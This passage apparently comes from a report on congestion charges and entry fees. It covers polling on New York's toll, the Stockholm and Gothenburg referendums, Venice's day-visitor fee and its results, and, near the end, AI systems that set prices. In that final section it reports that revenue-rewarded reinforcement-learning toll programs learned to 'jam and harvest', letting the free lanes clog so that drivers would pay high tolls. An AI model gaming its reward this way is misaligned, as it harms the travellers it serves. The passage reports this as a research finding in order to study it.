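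That can't easily account for the whole gap. If the toll made traffic 11 percent faster, bringing it to 8.50 miles per hour, then speeds without it would have fallen 9 percent in one year, to about 7.7. The sources probably also differ in which trips and hours they cover.

The toll will probably have a modest effect, partly because taxis and app-based cars such as Ubers account for nearly half of the miles driven in the zone, and their passengers pay a surcharge of $0.75 or $1.50 a trip instead of the $9 toll. Charles Komanoff, an analyst who supports the toll, proposed at a webinar that the city charge these cars by the minute. By his own traffic model, that would raise the same money and increase the speed gain in the zone from 4.3 to 6.4 percent.

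### Stockholm's trial and referendum

Stockholm got its charge through a political bargain. The Social Democrat who became mayor in 2002 had promised there would be no charge, but the Green Party demanded a trial as one of its conditions for supporting the national government. The transport economist Jonas Eliasson, who worked on the evaluation, describes the bargain in *The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (2014).

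Stockholm put on extra buses in August 2005 and started the charge on 3 January 2006. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor per crossing on weekdays, depending on the hour, up to 60 kronor a day. The charge stopped on 31 July, as planned. This sequence helped separate the effect of the buses from that of the charge. The buses alone had no noticeable effect on car traffic, the charge cut it within days, and most of the lost traffic returned in August.

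Stockholm residents voted on the congestion charge on 17 September 2006, the day of the general election, after living with the charge and then without it again. About 51 percent of the votes in the city were for keeping it, 46 percent were against, and the rest were blank. Commuters from neighbouring municipalities would also pay the charge but had no vote in the city's referendum. Several of these municipalities held their own polls, and most people who voted in them opposed the charge.

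The centre-right parties that won the national election had opposed the charge, but they brought it back in August 2007, planning to spend the money on roads instead of public transport. The Acadia Center puts support in the city at around 40 percent before the trial. Support eventually passed 60 to 70 percent.

### What New Yorkers told pollsters

New York never held a trial or a referendum, so the evidence on opinion comes from polls. The state's best-known series, from the Siena College Research Institute, starts with *Hochul Job Approval & Favorability Ratings Up a Little, Remain Negative* (2024), which was published a month before tolling began and found 51 percent against the governor's plan and 29 percent in favor. The institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) gives later figures.

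| Statewide poll | What voters had to judge | For the toll (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | The governor's decision to pause the toll | 23 | 45 |
| December 2024 | The governor's decision to start it at $9 | 29 | 51 |
| March 2025 | Whether it should remain or end | 33 | 40 |
| May 2025 | Whether it should remain or end | 39 | 41 |
| June 2025 | Whether it should remain or end | 37 | 44 |

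Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* described the change from December to May as a 20-point swing, since a 22-point deficit had shrunk to 2, but noted that the questions differed. In December, Siena asked about a decision by the governor. From March, it told voters that Governor Hochul said the toll was working and that President Trump called it an unfair tax on working commuters, then asked whether the toll should stay. It also recorded people who were "in the middle", 13 percent of the total in May. Some of the apparent drop in opposition since December may be opponents who moved into that group.

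In the three polls that used identical wording, support trailed opposition by 7, 2 and 7 points. The June poll had a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the other two had similar margins, a change of less than about six points in support or opposition between two polls could plausibly be chance. The polls therefore show at most a small rise in support and no clear fall in opposition.

Support had also been much higher once. In January 2019, before anyone had set a price or boundary, Siena found 52 percent of state residents in favour, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019). People like the idea of less traffic more than a particular bill, and support had not returned to that level by mid-2025.

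Streetsblog NYC's *Siena Poll* (2025) reports that city residents opposed the toll 56 to 32 percent in December but supported keeping it 42 to 35 percent in March. Opposition grew in the suburbs, where 30 percent supported the toll and 48 percent opposed it in March, as NY1 (2025) reported. By June, 29 percent supported it and 58 percent opposed it. Siena polls only New York State, so these figures exclude New Jersey drivers, many of whom pay the toll.

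Polls disagree on whether city voters changed their minds about the toll. Quinnipiac University (2025) found 41 percent for it and 54 percent against. Siena's poll of city voters in the same month found almost the same support but 19 points less opposition. Seven years earlier, Quinnipiac had found 42 percent for and 52 percent against, as reported in Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018). Its polls therefore show almost no change in opinion after two months of tolling.

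The most encouraging figure circulating in 2026 comes from the Acadia Center, which cites a recent poll in which 57 percent of city residents wanted the toll to continue. The center doesn't name the pollster or give the question. In November 2026 voters re-elected Hochul, who had launched the toll, and defeated several of its opponents, according to Colon's *Election Recap* (2026). People choose a governor for many reasons, so the election shows only that the toll didn't prevent her re-election.

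### Cities that voted no

Edinburgh held a referendum in February 2005 on charging drivers £2 a day to cross either of two boundaries, and 74 percent voted against it. In December 2008, 79 percent of voters in Greater Manchester rejected a charge of up to £5 a day, with majorities against it in all ten boroughs. People in both places voted without having experienced the charge.

Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, started charging in January 2013, and traffic across the boundary fell by about 12 percent in charged hours. A petition then forced a referendum in September 2014, and 57 percent voted against the charge. The vote was only advisory, and the council kept the charge because it had already committed the revenue to road and rail projects, including a rail tunnel under the city. Support rose somewhat after launch but stayed weaker than in Stockholm. One likely reason is that Gothenburg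 had less congestion, mostly at a few motorway junctions, so the charge looked more like a way to raise money.

London's westward extension of its charging zone also failed. It began in 2007, and Mayor Boris Johnson removed it at the end of 2010, after a consultation in which most respondents wanted it gone.

These cases matter because a scheme that voters reject beforehand never yields an "after" poll. Streetsblog NYC reproduces a well-known chart by the transport planner Daniel Firth, in which approval falls into a "valley of political death" just before launch and then recovers. Only charges that started can show this recovery. If politicians in some cities never introduced a charge because they could tell residents would keep hating it, those cities would be missing from the chart and the recovery would look more reliable than it is.

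Edinburgh might not have stayed hostile. Its 26 percent in favour is close to the 29 percent that Siena found across New York State in December 2024. An early majority against a charge is therefore a poor guide to whether people will get used to it, and we can't tell from the surviving schemes how often they do.

### Why support might rise after launch

Campaigners' favourite explanation is that people see the benefits. Partnership for New York City's *Poll* (2025) can be used to test this. The partnership, a business group that backs the toll, surveyed 1,203 New York voters in the toll's fourth week. Of these, 47 percent agreed that the toll had reduced traffic and 24 percent disagreed. But this had not yet increased support, as 27 percent supported the toll and 47 percent opposed it, almost the same as in Siena's December poll.

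The same survey found 66 percent support among people who drove into the zone several times a week. That figure is probably high partly because drivers who found the toll too expensive had already had four weeks to stop coming, which left those most likely to think it good value.

Another possibility is that the losses turned out smaller than people had feared. Opponents predicted that businesses would leave Manhattan, but the MTA reports that foot traffic and sales tax receipts rose in the first year. Without a comparison with similar districts, these figures can't show that the toll helped, but they do count against the worst predictions. Personal losses may also have been smaller than expected. Streetsblog Mass' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* describes a June 2026 poll in which 69 percent of Massachusetts voters said they would not pay to drive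 into downtown Boston, even with less traffic. As the article points out, many of them don't drive there now. Some may realize only after a toll launches that it costs them nothing.

People also get used to congestion charges. WNYC's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later* reported in January 2026 that the uproar in New York had largely faded. The most careful evidence for this explanation comes from Gothenburg, where Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton surveyed residents before and after the charge began. Their 2016 study found that attitudes improved, but neither bigger benefits than expected nor smaller personal costs explained the change. They attributed much of it to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever arrangement already exists. This bias would also explain why Siena found more support for keeping the toll than for starting it.

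If residents support a congestion charge because it is already in place, rising support is weaker evidence of legitimacy than it seems. They might have approved just as readily of having no charge, and an operator could count on support rising for a badly designed scheme too.

Spending the revenue well seems to win less public support than designers hope. Greater Manchester voters rejected a charge by almost four to one, although it came with nearly £3 billion of transport improvements, most of them due before any driver paid. In Stockholm, support kept rising after the government redirected the money from public transport to roads. The Lyon car-park survey found that who receives the money affects how fair a charge seems, but when an authority promises future trains, voters have to trust it to deliver them.

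In the Partnership's survey, 27 percent of voters supported the toll, but 59 percent thought Trump should let it continue. Even if everyone without an opinion on the toll wanted it to continue, at least 6 percent of voters must have opposed it and still wanted Trump to leave it alone. Quinnipiac found a similar gap in the city, where 54 percent opposed the toll but only 45 percent approved of Trump's move to end it. Some New Yorkers evidently thought the toll was a bad policy but didn't think Washington should decide, which a single approval figure would not show.

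### A fair price and an affordable one

The most common complaint about road charges is that they are unfair to people on low incomes. Manville (2026), in *Equity and Road Pricing*, argues that this complaint confuses fairness with affordability, and that a toll can have one without the other. A price is fair if it matches the cost that a person imposes on others, so a driver who causes $3 of harm should pay $3. A price is affordable if people can pay it without straining their budgets.

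Manville imagines a pickup truck with a rich driver and a poor passenger joining a crowded motorway. If they swap seats, the truck delays everybody else just as much, so income has no bearing on the fair price. On a road close to gridlock, one more vehicle can impose three to five times the cost that its own driver bears. Traffic also harms people who live beside busy roads and breathe the fumes, and they tend to be poorer than the people driving past.

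Affordability still matters, but Manville treats it as a reason to help people pay. Shops charge the same for bread whatever the customer earns, and the usual response to hunger is food aid, not free bread for everyone. The toll itself can fund this help. Lower-income households drive less, especially at peak hours, so helping those who struggle to pay would take only a modest share of the revenue.

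A New York commuter who pays the $9 charge five days a week for 48 weeks spends $2,160 a year, which is about 7 percent of a $30,000 income and under 1.5 percent of a $150,000 one.

Manville's distinction is useful because it shows that hardship alone doesn't prove a price is wrong. But it doesn't answer the objection that a price can exactly match the delay a driver causes and still be unfair to that driver. Suppose a hospital cleaner starts work in Manhattan at 5 p.m. and finishes after the last train home has left. The cleaner's car delays others as much as a banker's does, so a price based on delay is the same for both, but the banker could have taken the train. Holding people responsible for a delay usually assumes that they could reasonably have avoided causing it, and the cleaner couldn't. The toll also doesn't reduce traffic in this case, because a driver with no alternative will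 still drive.

Manville accepts that some drivers can't switch to the bus and would give low-income people cash. That would help a low-paid cleaner, but not a middle-income driver whose problem is the lack of a train. Manville could reply that people stuck behind that driver lose just as much time, whatever the driver's reasons. This is true, and it is a good reason not to exempt everyone who claims to have no choice, since a camera can't check the claim. It also strengthens the case for spending toll money in places with poor transport, such as the suburban counties that sued New York.

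Another difficulty, which Manville notes, is that the price depends on the value of drivers' time, and richer people's time counts for more. In the earlier example of a city centre with 2,000 cars an hour, one more car delays the others by 20 minutes in total. If their time is worth $30 an hour on average, the matching toll is $10. If it is worth $60, the toll is $20 for the same delay. A poor driver therefore pays more for delaying rich people than for delaying poor ones. Manville treats this as a problem of affordability, but a driver could also fairly object to the principle of valuing rich people's time more highly.

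New York's toll only roughly matches the costs drivers impose on others. A driver who goes two blocks to a garage pays the same $9 as one who circles for hours, and the toll is the same at 5:30 in the morning as at 5:30 in the afternoon.

Manville cites surveys and psychological research showing that people generally think road pricing unfair, are suspicious of prices that change often, and mind a price more when the thing used to be free. Manville thinks these perceptions are largely mistaken, but an authority that wants people's acceptance still has to deal with them. Some of the suspicion also concerns the authority more than the price. After the Edinburgh vote, Gaunt, Rye and Allen (2007) surveyed residents and found that car owners strongly opposed the charge, while people without cars supported it only weakly. Many residents did not understand the scheme or believe that it would cut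 congestion and improve public transport.

### What a designer should copy

The best lesson from Stockholm is to run a trial with a fixed end date. The trial let people judge the charge from experience, and switching the charge off showed what effect it had had. Stockholm added buses before the charge began, so people had an alternative from the first day and evaluators could separate the effect of the buses from that of the charge. A park agency could test timed entry in the same way for one summer, or a city could test an entry fee. Either should poll people with the same question before, during and after the trial, which New York's pollsters did not do, and include people who live outside the boundary.

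Earmarking the revenue for something that payers can use is also worth copying, though it limits a city's freedom to lower or end the charge later. New York collected $578 million in 2025 and can't cut the toll very far because it must fund transit projects. Gothenburg had committed its revenue before its referendum, so it kept the charge even though voters rejected it. A city that wants to act on a referendum's result should commit only the trial period's revenue until the votes are counted.

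Discounts should go to people who need them without making the zone free for a large group. Manville prefers giving people cash, which they can spend on train fare or anything else while still having a reason to drive less. Exemptions tend to grow. London exempted taxis when the city limited their number, but ride-hailing cars later qualified for the same exemption and crowded the streets. Exemptions also invite fraud, as California found with disabled drivers' parking permits. New York chose a partial discount. Drivers with household incomes up to $50,000 can register to pay half the peak toll after their first ten trips in a month, so a commuter with 20 trips pays $135 instead of $180. These drivers still have a reason to drive less, but someone who has to drive in only eight times a month gets no discount.

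A vote or formal review should come after people have lived with the charge long enough to judge it, and before the next increase. New York plans to raise its peak toll to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, which gives it two occasions for a review. The hardest choice is who gets a say. Stockholm's result depended on counting the city separately from its neighbours, and in New York the city and its suburbs want opposite things. Residents get most of the benefit of quieter streets while commuters pay much of the toll, so a vote limited to either group would have a predictable result that the other could easily dismiss.

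## Charging day visitors to enter a city

The argument over who gets a say is sharper in Venice because nobody who pays the entry fee can vote there. Since April 2024 the city has charged day visitors from outside Veneto, the surrounding region, to enter its historic centre on busy days. The fee is like a congestion charge for pedestrians, except that most of the people who crowd the streets are exempt.

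### Who pays, and why there is no limit

A 2018 Italian law allows Venice to charge for entry as an alternative to the tax that hotel guests pay, so nobody owes both. The fee applies from 8:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. on dates that the city publishes months ahead. It covers the old city but not islands such as Murano and Burano.

Many groups do not have to pay Venice's entry fee. Comune di Venezia's *Presentazione calendario 2025* (2024) lists residents, owners who pay property tax, workers, students, anyone staying overnight in registered lodgings in the municipality, and everyone who lives in Veneto. It also lists children under 14, disabled people and their companions, hospital patients and their visitors, close relatives of residents, and people visiting residents.

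In the first year, most people who were exempt from the fee still had to register online. Comune di Venezia's *Primi risultati* (2024) reports 3,618,114 daily registrations over 29 days, of which 485,062 (13 percent) included a payment. Overnight guests made up 39 percent of registrations, workers 18 percent and students 13 percent.

Venice sets no maximum number of entries and no threshold above which the price rises, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Venice, start of the new access fee with 45,000 applications* (2026). Opposition politicians have proposed a daily cap, but the mayor, Simone Venturini, says Italian law does not allow one, as ABC News' *Venice mayor proposes dynamic pricing for day-trippers with 50-euro ceiling* (2026) reports. Without a cap, the fee can reduce crowding only by putting people off.

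### Codes, stewards and fines

Visitors book on the city's website and receive a QR code showing that they have paid or are exempt. No barrier stops them on arrival, but stewards and inspectors check codes at about 15 places, chiefly around the railway station, the bus terminal and the San Zaccaria boat stop. Lonely Planet (2025) describes electric turnstiles at the main entry points, but the city's reports mention only the stewards and inspectors. *Contributo di accesso a Venezia 2026* (2025), a leaflet for visitors, warns that anyone without a valid code will have to sign a declaration about their status. The fine for having no ticket is €50 to €300, according to Dei Fiori's *Contributo di Accesso a Venezia 2025* (2025).

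Comune di Venezia's *Primi risultati 2025* (2025) reports about 140 staff on duty each day and over 445,000 checks in 54 days, or roughly 8,200 a day. About 61,000 people a day held a code, so inspectors made one check for every seven or eight codes. The checks led to about 2,500 written reports, some of which were only requests for more information. Either nearly everybody complied or people without codes knew how to avoid the inspectors.

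AI has a small role in this. A chatbot called Rivo handled about 7,500 exchanges with visitors in 2025, but it does not influence who pays.

In April 2026, Il Post's *Venezia comincia a fare sul serio* (2026) described a tougher approach, with inspectors writing about twice as many reports a day as in 2025. That pace did not last, according to Zazoom's *Ticket a Venezia oltre 2600 multe* (2026), which relays figures from the newspaper Corriere del Veneto. It gives just over 2,600 fines for the whole season, or 44 a day, compared with about 46 reports a day the year before.

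### Three seasons of results

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days charged | 29 | 54 | 60 |
| Price | €5 | €5, or €10 if booked late | €5, or €10 if booked late |
| Payments | 485,062 | 723,497 | more than 650,000 |
| Takings | €2.4 million | €5.4 million | €5.2 million |
| Payments per day | 16,726 | 13,398 | about 11,000 |

These figures count payments, so someone who comes on three charged days is counted three times. "Late" meant within the last few days before the visit.

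Published totals for 2025 range from 704,000 to 762,000. The city's website sold 704,467 tickets, 356,645 at €5 and 347,822 at €10. The revenue from these comes to exactly the €5,261,445 the city reported from online sales. Agreements with other sellers added 19,030 tickets, for a total of 723,497. Newspapers quote an average of 13,046 a day, which excludes those extra tickets, but the 2024 figure they compare it with seems to include them. With the extra tickets, the 2025 average is 13,398.

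The highest total, 762,476 payments, appeared later in *Tourism, in Venice the entrance fee beats abuse* (Ferrazza, 2026), which gives revenue of almost €5.5 million. That is about 39,000 more payments than the total of 723,497, but at most about €80,000 more revenue, or €2 per extra payment, when the cheapest ticket cost €5. Ordinary sales that the city had missed in July can't explain this, but refunded tickets might, if the later count includes them. The city's July slides already contained a similar discrepancy, with a table of daily sales that adds up to 704,467 and a chart with the same caption that adds up to 757,530. Of the three totals, 723,497 is the one to use because it is consistent with the revenue.

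Doubling the price for late booking did less than the city hoped. Almost half of the online buyers in 2025 paid €10. An early study for the city by CISET, a tourism research centre linked to Ca' Foscari University, had found that visitors in 2024 mostly booked well ahead, though this saved them no money. Some of the people who paid €5 in 2025 would therefore have booked early without the discount. In 2026 the average payment seems to have risen from about €7.50 to between €7.60 and €8, which suggests that slightly more than half paid the higher price.

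Venice's entry fee will return for 72 days between 26 March and 15 August 2027, with prices unchanged, according to Marchese's *Ticket di accesso, a Venezia tariffe invariate e 72 giornate nel 2027* (2026). But visitors will have to book at least ten days ahead to get the €5 price, so somebody who books a week ahead will pay €10, up from €5 in 2026. In September the city was still planning a top price of €30, according to Express' *Bis zu 30 Euro* (2026).

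### Whether the fee reduces crowding

InTrieste's *Venice Day-Tripper Fee Raises More Than €5 Million* (2026) reports that the city said in July 2026 that crowding seemed to have eased on the busiest days, though it called the data preliminary. A few days later the city put the daily average 32.3 percent below 2024, with far fewer days of very heavy inflow. Yet on 3 July the mayor, who had run the city's tourism policy when the fee began, said that €10 had not done enough to keep people away on peak days. He was then asking the government for permission to charge up to €50, which gave him a reason to stress the fee's weakness. The city also had a reason to stress the fee's success when the season closed.

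Part of the 32 percent fall comes from charging on quieter days. In 2024 Venice charged mainly at weekends and around holidays. It added Fridays in 2025 and more weekdays in 2026, which lowers the average even if no visitor changes plans. But the number of payers also fell on comparable days. On the nine Saturdays between mid-May and mid-July when Venice charged in both years, payments averaged about 16,850 in 2024 and 13,400 in 2025, a fall of a fifth, or slightly less with the 2025 agreement tickets included.

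The fee is only one possible reason for the decline. Overnight stays in the historic centre were already down 4.6 percent in the first five months of 2025, a period mostly before the season's first charged day. Zazoom's *Ticket d'accesso a Venezia incassi giù del 15 per cento* (2026) points out that it rained in April and May 2026 and was very hot in July. Some people may also have entered without paying, by coming after 4 p.m. or using a free code.

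The peaks matter more than the average because they were the reason for the fee. On the busiest day of 2024, 24,686 people paid. On the busiest day of 2025, the Friday after the May Day holiday, 24,951 people paid, although late bookers were paying twice as much.

Even a large fall in the number of paying day visitors would reduce Venice's crowds only slightly. In 2024 about 48,000 overnight guests registered each day, along with 17,000 day visitors who paid the fee, 7,500 people from Veneto and 2,700 relatives of residents, for a total of about 75,000. If a fifth of those who paid had stayed at home, the total would have fallen by about 3,300, or 4 percent.

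Critics have not proved that Venice's fee failed either, because arrivals can rise under a fee that works if they would otherwise have risen more. Giovanni Martini, a city councillor, called the fee a failure in May 2024, less than four weeks after it started, because arrivals had gone up (ANSA's *Venice entry fee a failure says councillor* (2024)). Wacogne and Salerno (2024), in *Conto alla rovescia*, concluded after the first season that tourist pressure had not fallen. In 2025 Monica Sambo of the opposition Democratic Party argued that, by the city's own admission, attendance had risen on some days (Hughes (2025), *Venice's daytripper fee raised €5 million in 2025*, Euronews). The city made the opposite mistake in 2024 when it reported that no charged day had matched the day-tripper peak of 30 April 2023, since most days fall short of a record with or without a fee.

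A proper test of the fee would count everybody in the city, including exempt visitors, and compare charged days with similar uncharged ones. Venice's calendar allows this comparison, because most Fridays were free in 2024 but carried a fee in 2025, while ordinary Thursdays were free in both years. Suppose phone data showed that average Friday visitors fell from 60,000 in 2024 to 56,000 in 2025, while Thursday visitors fell from 50,000 to 49,000. About 1,000 of the 4,000 drop on Fridays looks like the general decline, so the estimated effect of the fee is 3,000 fewer visitors. If some of those people came on Thursday instead, the estimate would overstate the drop in total visits, though moving people to quieter days was one of the city's aims.

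In CISET's early findings, the requirement to register seemed to cause a small drop in day trips by people from Veneto, even though they did not have to pay. The city had not intended this effect, and it dropped the requirement for them the following year.

### What residents and critics object to

Evidence of what Venetians think of the fee is more limited than the polling on New York's toll, and mostly indirect. Comune di Venezia's *Contributo di Accesso* includes written comments that the city collected from associations and residents. One commenter worries that tourism has left few other jobs in the city, but people who write in are not a representative sample. Voters elected Venturini mayor in 2026, which shows only that launching the fee did not stop him from winning.

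Residents may invite as many guests as they like, and in 2025 opponents of the charge boycotted it by giving their guest codes to tourists, in person and online. Registrations by residents' guests rose from 1,238 to 1,645 a day. The increase equals about 3 percent of the number of visitors who paid, so the boycott had a real but small effect.

Many objectors to Venice's entry fee dislike having to account for themselves in their own city. Residents never had to pay, but their friends and relatives had to register, and so did people commuting to work there. Of the 3.6 million registrations in 2024, 87 percent came from people who owed nothing. Italy's privacy regulator fined the city €10,000 because the way it checked exemptions broke basic data-protection principles, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Comune di Venezia*. Luigi Brugnaro, then the mayor, had defended the controls as light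 and "not invasive" (ABC News' *Venice officials defend day-tripper tax, but delay the decision on extending it*). The city later dropped registration for students and people from Veneto and reported no resulting problems, which suggests it had never needed much of this data. The guest exemption is still in dispute, and the council debated an amendment to it in December 2025 (Comune di Venezia's *Seduta Consiglio Comunale del 17.12.2025*, 2025).

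Critics also complain that an entry ticket turns a city into a museum. Lonely Planet reports that Matteo Secchi of the residents' group Venessia.com has warned that the fee could make Venice a "theme park". The comparison has some basis, since researchers have mostly studied this kind of visitor management in parks, museums, monuments and places of worship, according to *Il Contributo d'Accesso come misura di visitor management*. The journal Engramma (2026) titled its issue on the subject "Venezia città aperta" (Venice, open city). Venturini replies that the goal is to make crowded days more bearable, not "to turn Venice into a ticketed city".

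The more serious version of this complaint concerns housing. The historic centre has fewer than 48,000 residents and more than 51,500 tourist beds, according to a January 2026 count by the housing group Ocio. A fee on day visitors does not address this imbalance, and overnight guests are exempt. Venturini argues that the official population figure misses many students and seasonal workers. He also credits the fee with exposing illegal lets, because guests are exempt only if their host declares them. Ferrazza reports that the city's tax police found 202 illegal tourist lets in 2023, 63 in 2024 and 6 in 2025. Venturini's explanation is plausible, but the count also depends on how hard inspectors look, and a new national law on short lets took effect in the same period.

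Since 2020, Venice has also tracked mobile-phone data in a Smart Control Room. The city uses cameras and sensors to spot crowds and can temporarily close off congested areas. Officials insist that it does this with "absolute respect for privacy", according to Lonely Planet. In *Contributo d'accesso* (Albanese, Martella and colleagues, 2026), ten opposition councillors asked in June 2026 when the city would publish the control room's data and whether it had worked out how many visitors it can take. The data could help settle whether the fee works, and the people who designed the fee currently hold them. Without a figure for how many visitors the city can take, nobody can say on which days Venice is too full, or whether the fee has made those days rarer.

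There is good evidence for the suspicion that the real aim is money. According to a councillor's question in the records of the Comune di Venezia, the city's budget forecast that fee income would rise from €700,000 to €7 million in 2025. The city has also charged on more days each season. A fee that deterred everyone would raise nothing, so a city that budgets for €7 million expects most visitors to come anyway.

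In the fee's defence, Venturini says that maintaining Venice costs €100 million a year, and at least €1.5 million of the 2025 takings went to lower residents' waste tax. Visitors also create rubbish, which workers have to clear by handcart and boat. But these are arguments for a clean-up charge, and the city would do better to defend the fee as one. The councillors claim in their question that the fee has failed even as a source of money. This partly conflicts with the accusation that the fee's purpose is to raise money, though the city could have wanted the money and raised less than it hoped.

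### Whether locals should get in free

Letting everyone into Venice and charging some of them is much easier to defend than Greenwich's beach rule, which kept outsiders away altogether. But Venice still needs a reason for each exemption.

The usual reason for exempting locals from Venice's entry fee is that they already pay for the city's cleaning and repairs through taxes. This applies to residents and property owners, but not to people from Verona, who are also exempt although they live about 115 kilometres away and pay no Venetian waste tax. A family from Ferrara, which is nearer, pays the fee because it lives in a different region. A better reason for exempting some people from the region is that they may need to visit offices in Venice, the regional capital, but this would justify exempting only those errands, not leisure trips. The remaining reason is convenience, since exempting a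 large group saves its members and the city a lot of paperwork, and perhaps political disputes.

European law limits this kind of favouritism. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Italy for reserving free entry to some museums and monuments for people of pension age who were Italian or lived locally. Venice avoids the most obvious problem by using residence instead of nationality, but its rule still mostly favours Italians.

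Other sites charge foreigners more. In January 2026 the Louvre in Paris raised its ticket to €32 for visitors from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and kept it at €22 for everyone else. Taxes don't justify this difference either, because a German pays no more towards the Louvre than a Canadian does. Ability to pay doesn't justify it, since a teacher from Senegal pays €10 more than a banker from Frankfurt. The case for charging foreigners more is stronger at Machu Picchu, the Inca site in Peru, where a standard ticket in 2024 cost foreigners 152 soles and Peruvians 64. Foreign visitors there are richer on average than Peruvians, and Peruvians do fund the site. A rich visitor from Lima still gets the discount, but checking passports is much easier than checking incomes.

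### Places that count heads

Unlike Venice, Machu Picchu and the Louvre also limit the number of visitors. Peru sells Machu Picchu tickets for set entry times, and since 2024 has admitted 4,500 people on ordinary days and up to 5,600 on the busiest ones. The gate makes the cap enforceable, but it doesn't stop the authorities from raising the cap. The limit was 2,500 in the early 2010s, and local businesses that depend on visitors have pressed for more places. The authorities also hold back about 1,000 tickets a day for sale in the nearby town, which helps people who didn't book months ahead but produces long queues there.

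The Louvre limits entry to about 30,000 people a day. It had 8.7 million visitors in 2024, down from a record 10.2 million in 2018. The cap has probably held numbers down, although fewer tourists also came from China after the pandemic. Crowding is still a problem, and in June 2025 the museum opened hours late because staff walked out over it. Most visitors head for the *Mona Lisa*, so limiting entry to the building does little to reduce crowding in that room.

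In 2021, after a residents' petition, Amsterdam's council set a ceiling of 20 million overnight stays a year, but the city does not control entry. *turisti tra overtourism e mutazione antropologica* (2026) reports that the city passed 23 million in 2025 and that a group of residents has taken the council to court. The ceiling gave those residents a commitment to hold the council to, which Venetians lack. A hard cap would be difficult to enforce in Venice because people arrive by train, bus, car and boat, and many have a right to be there. The city could still publish a ceiling and report each day how close it came.

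## Deciding how far an AI may change prices and quotas in real time

Venice publishes its charging days and prices months ahead, so a day visitor pays the same on a wet Saturday with half-empty streets as on a packed one. Software could change the price every hour based on the size of the crowd, but visitors would then leave home without knowing what they would pay. The operator has to decide how much certainty about prices to give up, and for what benefit.

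### A pricing rule anyone can check

An adaptive system repeatedly measures the crowd, forecasts how it will change, adjusts the price or the number of places, and observes the result. Some systems leave out the forecast. Washington State runs express lanes near Seattle, where solo drivers can pay to avoid the traffic in the free lanes alongside. According to *Tolling on SR 167*, published by the state transport department (WSDOT), a computer counts the cars in the express lanes, measures their speed and updates the toll every few minutes. The toll rises as the lanes fill, so that fewer drivers enter.

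Suppose a park wants no more than 1,000 people on site and updates its entry price every hour by this rule:

new price = old price + €0.01 × (people on site − 1,000)

| Time | People on site | Price without a cap | Price with a €10 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1,000 | €5 | €5 |
| 11:00 | 1,400 | €9 | €9 |
| 12:00 | 1,200 | €11 | €10 |
| 13:00 | 900 | €10 | €9 |

A family of four that checks the price at 10:00 and drives for two hours expects to pay €20 but is charged €44 at the gate. Having driven that far, most families would probably pay, so the rise costs them €24 and does little to reduce crowding. The cap lowers the charge to €40. It also lowers the 13:00 price from €10 to €9 per person, because the software subtracts €1 from €10 instead of €11.

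The rule reacts late. By noon the crowd has shrunk by 200, but the price still goes up because the site is over its target. At 13:00 the park has room for 100 more people but charges twice what it did in the morning. Toll roads have both problems. *Highway Managed Lane Usage and Tolling for Mixed Traffic Flows*, a 2024 paper on express lanes, describes tolls that rise too late to stop traffic breaking down, and flows that become unstable as drivers respond to changing differences in price and speed between lanes.

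A forecast helps with both. If the software predicts at 11:00 that only 1,050 people will be on site at noon, it can apply the rule to that number and charge €5.50 instead of €9. But visitors can check a head count more easily than a prediction, and a wrong prediction makes the price wrong too.

The software can also change the number of places. If 900 people are on site and it forecasts that 150 will leave in the next hour, it can release 250 places and expect 1,000 people inside. If only 50 leave, there will be 1,100. Cutting the quota without warning is harsher than raising the price, because a family that arrives after the last place has gone can't get in at all.

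### What changes when the software learns its own rule

In the park example, a person chose the target and the one-cent step. A reinforcement-learning system instead learns its own rule, called a policy, from the scores that its earlier prices earned. The operator makes its political choice by deciding what earns a score, or reward.

The earlier example of a site with 1,000 places shows how much a system's prices depend on what it is rewarded for. Take a quiet day, when only 1,000 people would come even if entry were free. As before, the most a person would pay ranges from nothing to €20 in the lower-income half and from nothing to €30 in the higher-income half. A system rewarded for admitting as many people as the site can hold would charge nothing and admit everyone. A system rewarded for revenue would charge €12 and collect €6,000, but it would leave half the places empty and admit only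 200 people from the lower-income half and 300 from the higher-income half.

On the busy day in the original example, with four times as many people, both systems would charge €18 if they had to stay within 1,000 places, so an official who compared them only in August would find no difference.

A system rewarded only for admitting equal numbers of higher-income and lower-income people would make entry free every day, because any single price above zero admits more higher-income than lower-income people in this example. On the busy day, it would then need a lottery to choose among 4,000 people.

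Rewarding an AI for revenue can also produce unintended behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Pricing of Express Lanes* (Pandey and Wang, 2019), the source of the tolling program described earlier, reports that versions rewarded for revenue learned to "jam and harvest". They let the free lanes clog, then charged high tolls to drivers who wanted to escape them. The paper proposes changes to the reward to prevent this.

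The learning program raised up to 9.5 percent more revenue than a simpler feedback rule, or cut total travel time by up to 10.4 percent, depending on what it was rewarded for. The feedback rule corrects the toll according to measured traffic. An operator can weigh the program's best-case gains against the loss of a formula that it could publish and explain.

Kadem, Ameli and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach*, simulated a three-hour morning rush on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota. One program set fares for a profit-seeking ride service. Another, standing in for a public authority, set discounts on bus and metro fares based on where people started and finished. The researchers trained the authority's program separately for each of three goals, changing only the reward, to see how the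 results changed.

| Goal of the authority's program | Travellers' total cost | Emissions (kg per hour) | Inequality of benefits (Gini index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low travel cost | $250,000 | 1,103 | 0.63 |
| Low emissions | $260,000 | 859 | 0.64 |
| Evenly spread benefits | $260,000 | 889 | 0.55 |

The program trained for low travel cost had costs about 4 percent lower than the program trained for low emissions, but it produced 28 percent more emissions. The program trained for even benefits did best on the Gini index, where a lower number means that people gain more equally, but only matched the emissions program on two other standard measures of inequality. An instruction to make access equal is therefore incomplete until somebody chooses the measure. The Gini index also doesn't favour poorer travellers, and it can be low when everybody gains very little.

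When the authority offered no discounts, the ride service's program lowered fares to attract passengers, ran short of cars in the right places, and raised fares again. Traffic speed across the network rose and fell with these swings.

### Why most of the evidence comes from simulation

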